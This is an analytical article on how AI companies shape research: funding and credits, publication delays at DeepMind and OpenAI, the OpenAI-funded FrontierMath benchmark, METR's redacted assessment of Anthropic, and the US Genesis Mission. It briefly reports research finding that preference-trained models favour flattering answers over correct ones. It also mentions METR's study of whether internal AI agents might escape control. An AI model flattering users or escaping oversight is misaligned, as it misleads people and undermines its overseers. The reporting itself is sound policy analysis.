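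The study nevertheless found no correlation between a firm's use of AI and its revenue per employee, an unwelcome result for a company that sells AI to businesses. This is evidence against assuming that payment always affects what researchers report, though one such result can't show that it never does.

AI companies also support outside research by giving away credits for using their models. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among the companies that have given it access to models and free tokens. Unlike a cash grant, credits work only on the donor's models, so they encourage recipients to study those models and write software that depends on them. The donor can also decline to renew the credits after an unwelcome paper, though none of these companies is known to have done so to METR.

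Researchers who hope to work for a company also have a reason not to annoy it, and the companies pay far more than universities do. This influence is almost impossible to measure, because a scientist who drops a project critical of a company for the sake of a future job leaves no record.

Some researchers work for a university and a company at the same time. Yann LeCun was a professor at New York University while holding senior research posts at Meta for more than a decade. Such joint appointments can benefit science, because students get access to industrial computing and company staff keep the academic habit of publishing. But outsiders may find it hard to tell which role a professor is speaking in. Joint appointments also make it harder to compare companies with universities. Strauss and colleagues assigned each author to a single institution, so a paper by someone with posts at both New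 York University and Meta counts for only one of them.

The conflict is more serious when the second post controls public money. Matt Clifford chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which invests British taxpayers' money in ambitious research, much of it involving AI. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had hired Clifford, who intended to keep the ARIA post. Chi Onwurah (2026), who chairs a science committee in the House of Commons, called this "a clear conflict of interest" and described the new job as a lobbying role.

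Officials had known of the plan since July 31 and thought they could manage the conflict of interest. According to a letter from the science minister, McDonald (2026), they had agreed that Clifford would stay out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic and that information from ARIA would not be used to Anthropic's advantage. Clifford resigned on September 6, four days after the announcement, but stayed until November 6 while the government looked for a successor. During those two months ARIA could not agree to any partnership with Anthropic. That rule was easy to enforce, but the restriction on using ARIA's information is much harder to enforce because Clifford cannot be made to forget which research proposals looked promising.

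### Papers that appear late or not at all

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months for publication, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind refused to release some papers, including ones with sensitive information about Gemini, its main model.

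Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one researcher who could not imagine DeepMind "putting out the transformer papers for general use now". Google scientists introduced the transformer in 2017, and nearly every language model since has used some version of it. OpenAI built ChatGPT on the design, so Google had good commercial reasons to regret publishing it. DeepMind replied that its new publication rules still let its teams publish and contribute to the wider field.

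A six-month publication delay can cover a whole generation of AI models, though it would be mild in most sciences. Even open-weight models trail the best public ones by only about three months. Rivals may also rediscover a method during the delay, in which case the embargo wastes their effort without protecting much.

The publication figures are consistent with the scientists' account but don't confirm it. Strauss and colleagues found that DeepMind's output of papers on generative AI fell between 2023 and 2024, more steeply than at any other institution they were willing to compare. But output also fell at Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington. Universities have no commercial model like Gemini to protect, so part of the decline must have another cause, such as delays in indexing new papers. DeepMind had also taken on product work that would have left its staff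 less time to write.

Meta reduced its open research by cutting staff at FAIR, its basic research laboratory, known since 2013 for publishing papers and code. In October 2025 the company cut about 600 jobs in its AI division, including some at FAIR, but spared a newer team building its next models. Alexandr Wang, who ran the division, told employees that a smaller group would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. His explanation leaves out what other scientists lose when a laboratory like FAIR shrinks. LeCun, who had founded FAIR, announced the following month that he was leaving to start a company.

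WIRED reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on how AI might harm the economy (quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*). Four unnamed people told WIRED that this reluctance had contributed to the departure of at least two economic researchers. One of those researchers, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Cunningham then joined METR.

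OpenAI replied that it had hired a chief economist and widened the team's scope. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, urged staff to act as a responsible leader in AI and take responsibility for outcomes, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. Kwon's position has some merit, since a company that causes a problem should do more than write papers about it. But economists and governments cannot prepare for job losses that OpenAI has measured but not disclosed.

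An earlier complaint came from Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on preparing for AGI and left in October 2024, partly to publish more freely. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI then disbanded his team and moved its members elsewhere in the company.

The August 2026 study suggests that OpenAI will still publish some disappointing economic results, but it does not fully address Cunningham's complaint. A finding that AI has not raised revenue may put off customers, but the four people who spoke to WIRED were worried about findings that AI destroys jobs, which may lead governments to regulate it. Outsiders cannot tell how many papers with such findings exist, because no company publishes a list of the papers it has refused to release.

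Companies have still published a large body of important open work. In Strauss and colleagues' sample, corporate papers averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for academic papers. After allowing for subject, a corporate paper had roughly a 9% chance of being among the most cited 1%, compared with 1% or 2% for an academic paper. Citations partly reflect fame and computing power, and companies often refine ideas that began in universities, but the citations still indicate that scientists find the work useful.

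Some of that work also reflected badly on its publisher. Anthropic's researchers showed that people, and the automated judges trained on their preferences, sometimes prefer a well-written flattering answer to a correct one, so training a model to please people can make it less truthful. This is a fault in the method that made commercial chatbots possible. Companies evidently publish bad news about their products, at least when the whole industry shares the fault and competitors gain no advantage from it.

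### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch AI, which announced it in November 2024, had paid mathematicians several hundred dollars or more for each problem and told them to keep the problems confidential. The best models at the time could solve only about 2% of them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved 25%.

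On the same day, Epoch AI revised its paper on FrontierMath to disclose that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, which many of the mathematicians had not known. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a LessWrong post that drew attention to the case, most people had assumed the questions and answers would stay entirely private and that only Epoch AI would run the test.

The next month, Epoch AI explained more fully in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see both the questions and the solutions. The exception was a set of 50 problems, still unfinished at the time, for which OpenAI would get only the questions. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. OpenAI's competitors therefore could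 not study the test as OpenAI could.

Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly. It asked before the November announcement but got permission only shortly before OpenAI announced o3. However, the contract did not stop Epoch AI from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and Epoch AI accepted that it should have told them systematically. The Decoder reports that Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI told critics "we should have pushed harder" for the right to be open.

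There is no evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, and the two organizations had a verbal agreement that it would not. But outsiders cannot easily check a verbal agreement, and a company can benefit from seeing a test without training on it. It can identify the branches of mathematics where its model is weak and collect more training data for them, or test several versions of the model and announce the one with the best score.

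The 50 reserved problems can reveal gross cheating but not a modest advantage. Suppose a model solves 25% of the 250 problems whose solutions its developer has seen and 15% of the other 50. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight. A gap between 60% and 15% would be too large to credibly attribute to chance.

Epoch AI promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly at the outset. It also contacted the original contributors individually. OpenAI commissioned another set of even harder problems, so the funding arrangement continued with better disclosure. That seems reasonable, because Epoch AI had approached several possible funders, and good tests are expensive public goods that every developer would like somebody else to pay for. Having several companies share the cost, or a public agency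 pay, would be better still, because no single developer would then own the test that measured its progress.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Companies sometimes let outsiders examine their unpublished work. METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending October 29, 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on computing, staffing and the performance of unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyze the data.

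METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so readers can check only part of the reasoning. The public evidence comes largely from an index that combines many benchmark scores. On that index, Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. From the public evidence alone, a reader could reasonably conclude that the acceleration was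 slight or that it was dramatic. Most of the evidence that led METR to favor a doubling was redacted.

Anthropic told METR that it had removed information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR cannot easily dismiss this as an excuse, because it worries about how fast AI is advancing. But the information is also worth a great deal to Anthropic, which was two weeks from selling its shares to the public when the assessment appeared. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic removed the information for safety or commercial reasons, and the same is true of the hidden limits on Claude Fable 5.

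Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between making models more capable and making them safer. It did so midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. Outsiders could have learned from the check how much of the company's effort goes into safety, which they can't learn by counting published papers.

METR disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without this conflict of interest reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions.

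So far this has not stopped METR from criticizing Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey. METR assessed the August version in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the models then posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

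METR could reach that view because it had read the private version of the August report. The public version stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company thought a higher figure plausible. One of Anthropic's main indicators implied 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but it gave readers a less worrying impression than the evidence did. They would probably not have learned this without an outside reviewer.

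Companies do not always redact heavily. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it identifies. That report was about whether AI agents inside the companies might escape control, whereas the later assessment was about how Anthropic improves its models so quickly, which is what rivals would most like to know.

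Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and would accept the redactions if the alternative were no report, but he thinks the US Congress should demand the full version. British members of Parliament have already asked for it. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's office for the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4, saying the material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White acknowledged that the refusal "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

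Liam Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee that had requested a copy, replied the same day. He argued that a good reason for not publishing something does not justify withholding it from a committee that will keep it confidential. This is a strong point, because rivals would learn nothing from a copy that stayed secret. But a committee of politicians might leak it and would need expert help to judge it. Byrne gave Anthropic until December 11 to hand over a copy.

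## Public laboratories, private models: the Genesis Mission and publicly funded alternatives

The British committee had nothing to offer Anthropic in return when it asked for METR's full report. Governments are in a stronger position when AI companies want something from them. The US government has huge scientific datasets, some of the world's fastest supercomputers, and thousands of scientists who can test a model's suggestions. It is combining these with the companies' models and chips through a program called the Genesis Mission. How much the public gains will depend partly on agreements that are mostly undisclosed.

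### What the government and the companies contribute

President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission on November 24, 2025. His order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), puts the Department of Energy, which has 17 national laboratories, in charge. The department must build a shared platform where approved researchers can use its supercomputers, federal data, robotic laboratories and AI models trained for particular sciences. The Department of Energy (2026) says the goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

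More than 15 agencies had joined the Genesis Mission by July 2026. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists what they will supply. NASA has over 150 petabytes of data from telescopes and spacecraft. The Department of Veterans Affairs has health records and the Million Veteran Program, a collection of genetic data from volunteers, and plans to use them to train models that detect disease earlier. A company could not easily buy or recreate either agency's data. Three of the 18 research challenges on the White House's list concern nuclear weapons or nuclear materials, so some results will stay secret even if the companies want to publish them.

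The department announced memorandums of understanding with 24 organizations in December 2025. insideHPC's *Genesis Mission* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and AMD among them. Such memorandums usually commit the signers to very little. OpenAI signed its memorandum "to explore opportunities" for working together, according to the company's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025).

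Firmer offers came through the Genesis Mission Consortium, which the department set up in February 2026 to coordinate its partners. *White House Announces Over $6B in Science Initiatives* (Edwards, 2026) lists the pledges that eleven companies made in October.

| Company | Pledge |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | $1 billion |
| AMD | $500 million |
| OpenAI | $200 million |
| Anthropic | $150 million |
| Google | $150 million |
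| AMP | $100 million |
| Emerald AI | $100 million |
| Amazon Web Services, Armada, Crusoe and Micron | $50 million each |
| Total | $2.4 billion |

The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD account for more than 60% of the total. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together pledged $500 million, about a fifth. According to Anthropic's *Partnerships*, the company will spread its share over three years, which works out to $50 million a year.

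These pledges consist of AI tools and compute credits, as Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. Credits are worth less than the same amount of cash. In October, Anthropic also agreed to give government partners a 40% discount on Claude. If its $150 million pledge is measured at list prices, and the national laboratories qualify for the discount, the laboratories could have bought the same usage for $90 million. Anthropic presumably spends even less than that to serve the requests.

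Scientists can still do a lot of research with $90 million worth of Claude credits. But like the credits that companies give METR, they work only on the donor's products, so a laboratory will have to pay or start again when they run out. The department wants anything made for the mission to be "architecture-agnostic", which presumably means it should run on different makers' chips. That does more to protect laboratories from depending on a chipmaker such as Nvidia than on a model developer such as OpenAI.

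Companies also have some influence over which projects go ahead. The department's main call for proposals, worth $293 million, required every large team to have a private partner, though small teams could apply without one. A biologist with a large project that interested no company would have had to shrink it or look for money elsewhere. Companies were the largest group of participants in the first 278 awards, ahead of universities and national laboratories.

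### Which terms are public

The order leaves most ownership questions to the energy secretary, who must set policies on who owns and licenses inventions, including those from experiments that an AI directs, and on how to protect trade secrets. Partnerships must also "maximize public benefit". But the order creates no right enforceable in court against the government, so a scientist who thought a deal favored a company could not use the order to sue.

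The Department of Energy has published a sample of the agreements that funded teams sign. *Sample OT and Project Agreements for DE FOA 0003612 REV1a* leaves the division of intellectual property among the collaborators to a separate project agreement for each team. "OT" stands for "other transaction", a flexible kind of federal contract. The government's license under the Bayh-Dole Act does not automatically apply to inventions made under these contracts, so the public's rights depend on how the department words each one.

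| Subject | What the order and the sample establish | What does not appear to be public |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | The department must vet outside users and enforce privacy, security and export rules | Which companies may use which datasets, and whether they may train commercial models on them |
| Inventions | Each team's project agreement divides the rights among the collaborators | The signed project agreements |
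| Models | The department must draw up model-sharing agreements | Who keeps the weights of a model trained on federal data |
| Publication | The secretary must report publications to the president | Whether companies can delay or block a team's paper |
| Company pledges | Amounts and general kinds of support | The conditions attached to the credits |

Suppose a national laboratory supplies 20 years of measurements on battery materials, a university designs the experiments, and a company adapts its model to the measurements. The team finds a better electrolyte. The project agreement determines whether the university can license the electrolyte to any manufacturer or the company gets exclusive rights. The adapted model may be worth more than the electrolyte, since it could help find others. If the company keeps the model's weights, it will have turned public measurements into a private product,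 whereas other scientists can use the model if the laboratory keeps them.

The undisclosed terms may give the public generous rights, and companies have legitimate trade secrets. But a university negotiating its first agreement cannot find out what others obtained, while a company that has signed twenty knows what universities will accept. The department could correct this by releasing the clauses on ownership and publication with the technical details removed.

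The secretary must also send the president a yearly report on the mission's partnerships, publications and "measurable scientific advances". The first was due by November 24, 2026. The order does not require anyone to publish the reports.

### Spending and results after one year

The mission's largest figures are promises. In July, the White House announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments, covering research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and facilities. By November, industry had promised $2.5 billion, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). Japan became the first foreign partner in June, in what the two governments called a $1 billion partnership.

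The actual awards are smaller. The department announced over $320 million of investments in December 2025 (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science*, 2025) and opened the $293 million call in March. In October it chose 12 projects for larger second-phase awards and six for first-phase awards. The second-phase awards total $159 million (Graham, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, 2026), or about $13 million each. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (Department of Energy, 2026) counts 297 projects in the first year.

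These figures measure funding and projects, not discoveries. The department has unveiled the platform, but it chose the first large group of teams only in July, and few experiments produce a publishable result in four months. It is too early to judge whether the mission has succeeded scientifically.

Money is the more immediate problem. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, told Wilkinson that it is "limited by funding". The White House requested $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027, and both chambers of Congress rejected the request. The Senate's draft would give three offices about $467.8 million for work related to the mission. Congress had not passed a final figure by late November.

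Critics think the mission distracts from cuts elsewhere. Democrats argue that the administration's talk of a "golden age" hides damage to American science, according to *Trump officials herald a 'golden age' of science* (Riddle, 2026). *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told Congress total federal research funding would fall in 2027. Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research money to Genesis, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

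The cuts matter even if Gil is right, because the mission depends on ordinary research outside it. AlphaFold relied on the Protein Data Bank, which laboratories had filled over five decades for other purposes. If a government paid for models by closing laboratories, it would have less new data for training later models.

The administration also describes its goal in two ways. The energy department wants to double the productivity of research, while the White House wants to double its output. If AI made each research dollar 10% more productive but the budget fell by 20%, output would be 12% lower, since 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88. The department could then report progress even though research output had fallen. Counting papers or patents would not settle whether output had grown, because AI makes both easier to produce.

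### Public computers and fully open models

Governments and charities have tried other ways to give scientists the kind of resources AI companies have. Some provide shared computers, and others train models and give them away.

| Program | Size | Cost | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource (United States) | More than 400 research teams by autumn 2025 | A federal task force proposed $2.6 billion over six years for a full version | Pilot since January 2024; the National Science Foundation sought an operator for a lasting version in September 2025 |
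| Apertus (Switzerland) | Models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters | About $27 million of computing for the larger model, at an assumed $3 per chip-hour | Released in September 2025; anyone may download it |
| AI gigafactories (European Union) | Seven centers; the original plan was for about 100,000 advanced chips in each | About €30 billion | Planned |
| OLMo 3 (Ai2, a nonprofit in Seattle) | Models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters | About $2.75 million of computing for the larger model, at $2 per chip-hour | Released in November 2025; anyone may download it |

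The National AI Research Resource lets American academics apply for shared computing time, datasets and trained models. Researchers propose the projects, so it comes closest to the way public science normally chooses its problems. Its weakness is that the pilot relied heavily on gifts. At the start, Nvidia pledged $30 million and Microsoft $20 million, both mostly in products and services. The National Science Foundation's 2025 call offered up to $35 million over five years for an operations center. That would pay for running the service, but not for computers on anything near the scale the task force wanted.

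Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed Apertus with the national supercomputing center. They published the weights, the training code, and the means to reconstruct the training data, which excludes websites whose owners had objected to AI training. About 40% of the data is in languages other than English. The cost in the table is calculated from the technical report's estimate that training the larger model takes about 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million chip-hours. The cost excludes salaries, failed experiments and the purchase of the supercomputer.

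Public models can become outdated quickly. More than 1,000 researchers from over 70 countries built BLOOM, an earlier public model, and French public research bodies paid for its training. Koth judges that BLOOM matched OpenAI's GPT-3 on standard benchmarks when it came out in mid-2022. GPT-3 was two years old by then, and ChatGPT appeared a few months later. A public model needs funding for successors, which is harder to obtain than funding for a launch.

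OLMo is a nonprofit version of the same idea. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen founded its developer, Ai2, which publishes OLMo's training data, code and intermediate versions as well as its weights. In 2025, the National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised Ai2 $152 million in money and equipment, about half each, to develop open models for science, so Ai2 depends partly on the leading chipmaker.

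Full openness lets scientists inspect and change a model's training data, a benefit that has little to do with benchmark scores. When Mario Rodríguez Mestre wondered whether Claude had learned about his team's enzymes from their drafts, only Anthropic could search the training data. With OLMo, he could have searched it himself. A scientist can also remove some of the data, retrain a small version and see what changes. This makes open models better for studying AI itself, though frontier models may be better tools for many other kinds of research.

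The European Union is concentrating on computers rather than a particular model. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for up to five gigafactories. Xinhua reported that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, spoke of seven for about €30 billion at a meeting of EU leaders in Dublin in November 2026. Private investors are to share the cost, and they will want paying customers, so scientists will benefit only if governments reserve computing time for them or pay for it. The gigafactories will probably buy most of their chips from American companies.

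### How public budgets compare with a company's

Anthropic must pay about $70.7 billion for compute in the twelve months after September 2026, under the commitments it disclosed for its stock market listing. That is about 150 times the $467.8 million that the Senate's draft would provide for a year of the Genesis Mission, and 27 times what the American task force wanted to spend on the National AI Research Resource over six years.

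The chip counts are a little closer. No gigafactories exist yet, but seven with 100,000 chips each would have 700,000 in total. Anthropic agreed in October 2025 to use up to a million of Google's chips, and it has since made large deals with other suppliers. The comparison is rough because chips differ a good deal in speed, but all the gigafactories together might have less capacity than one company obtained from one supplier.

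The comparison overstates how much compute science lacks, because Anthropic uses much of its compute to serve paying customers, which a public program does not have to do. At $3 per chip-hour, the Senate's $467.8 million would rent about 156 million chip-hours, enough to run 17,800 chips for a year or to train about 17 models the size of Apertus. Much of the money would go to staff and laboratories, but a government could afford large training runs if it chose to spend the money on them.

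A good training run also depends on things a government could not easily buy. The companies have private training methods, years of failed experiments to learn from, and researchers whom universities cannot afford. A government that matched a company's computer but not its staff would probably get a worse model. To hire those researchers, it would have to compete with companies that pay them in shares.

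### Build, buy or set conditions

James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, thinks the traditional relationships between universities, industry and government "need to be rethought and reset". He argues in Nuwer (2026), *James Manyika*, that most academic and national laboratories lack the data and compute to train AI models. He therefore sees close partnership between frontier companies and academic scientists as the main way forward, though he acknowledges continuing progress on lighter models.

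Manyika is right about the most capable general models, but he is less convincing about science as a whole, because many scientific models, such as MIT's Boltz-1, are much smaller. The national laboratories also hold data that Google does not. He explains why both sides might want a partnership, but not who should own the results, a question in which Google has an obvious interest.

Koth argues for building public AI infrastructure that is permanently accessible and accountable. He says scientific institutions are well placed to provide it because openness is already part of their culture. Only a public owner can promise that a model will still be available in 20 years on terms that do not depend on a company's profits. The energy department has already worked on its own science model, AuroraGPT, and the order calls for more such models in particular fields.

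But Koth also points out that models become less accurate as the world changes, so somebody has to maintain them. He worries about "AI nationalism", in which governments treat AI as an asset to defend against other countries. The Genesis order fits that description fairly well, since it describes a race for "global technology dominance" and only vetted users may enter the platform. Public ownership would remove the profit motive, but a government can keep a discovery secret as easily as a company can. Upholding Robert Merton's norm that findings belong to the whole community would require explicit rules under either owner.

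Building a general model from scratch also looks wasteful when good open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. A national laboratory can download one, adapt it to its own data, and keep it indefinitely. A laboratory that will not use a Chinese model would still be only about six months behind, and for most research, permanent access is worth that delay. Public money would achieve more if spent on models for particular sciences and on fully open models like OLMo and Apertus, which companies have little reason to make.

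Governments have to buy access to the strongest models or accept it as a gift when their work needs them. The Aspen Institute's *Building the Future of Science* (2026), a policy playbook from an American nonprofit, drew on 47 participants from seven countries, including people from universities, governments and technology companies. One of its central questions is how public research institutions can secure "sustained access" to computing and expertise, which a three-year pledge of credits does not provide.

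A government could make its purchases more useful to science by asking for a few specific conditions:

- The company keeps a dated version of the model available until a funded project ends.
- It does not train on the project's questions or data without permission.
- Researchers may publish what they find about the model, including its failures.
- The company takes no share in discoveries unless its own staff helped to make them.

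These conditions would be a small concession for a company compared with giving up its weights. But governments may not be able to obtain these conditions with money alone. If all of the Senate's $467.8 million went to Anthropic, it would add less than 1% to the company's yearly revenue at its recent rate. A company short of computing capacity might also prefer customers who ask for less. Governments would do better to negotiate together, as hospitals do when they buy drugs, or to offer something that other customers do not have.

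Data is the best candidate for government leverage. The Protein Data Bank cannot set terms on structures it has already put in the public domain, but nobody outside the government can use veterans' health records without permission. The Aspen playbook notes that rules on data determine what research people can do, who can do it and under what conditions. A government that controls access can therefore ask for something in exchange and write it into an enforceable contract.

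UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data from half a million British volunteers, has done this for years. Researchers from companies and universities may apply to use the data, and they must return their results so that others can build on them. Four drug companies paid £100 million towards sequencing all the volunteers' genomes, in return for a head start of about nine months before other approved researchers could use the sequences. Even a temporary advantage was evidently worth a good deal to them.

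The same approach could work for the Genesis Mission, with some changes. Companies should not be required to publish the weights of models trained on federal health records, since models can memorize parts of their training data and reveal them later. The government could instead keep such a model on its own computers and let any approved scientist query it, including those who compete with the company that helped train it. For data without personal details, such as NASA's images or measurements of battery materials, the government could require companies to publish the weights after a year or two.

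Companies may object that releasing the weights would also give away their methods. This concern is fair when a laboratory adapts a company's best model, because publishing the adapted model would reveal most of the original. The parties could avoid this by adapting an open-weight model, or by publishing the cleaned data and test results while keeping the company's model private. Strict terms could also drive away small companies that cannot afford lawyers, so a standard contract would work better than negotiating separately for each dataset.

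If the government asks too much, companies may not agree to use the data, and a veteran with heart disease would gain nothing from it. But eleven companies have already pledged $2.4 billion in tools and credits to the mission, which suggests they want to take part. The government will have the most influence before it hands over the data, because once a company has trained a model on the records, a new contract cannot easily remove what the model has learned.
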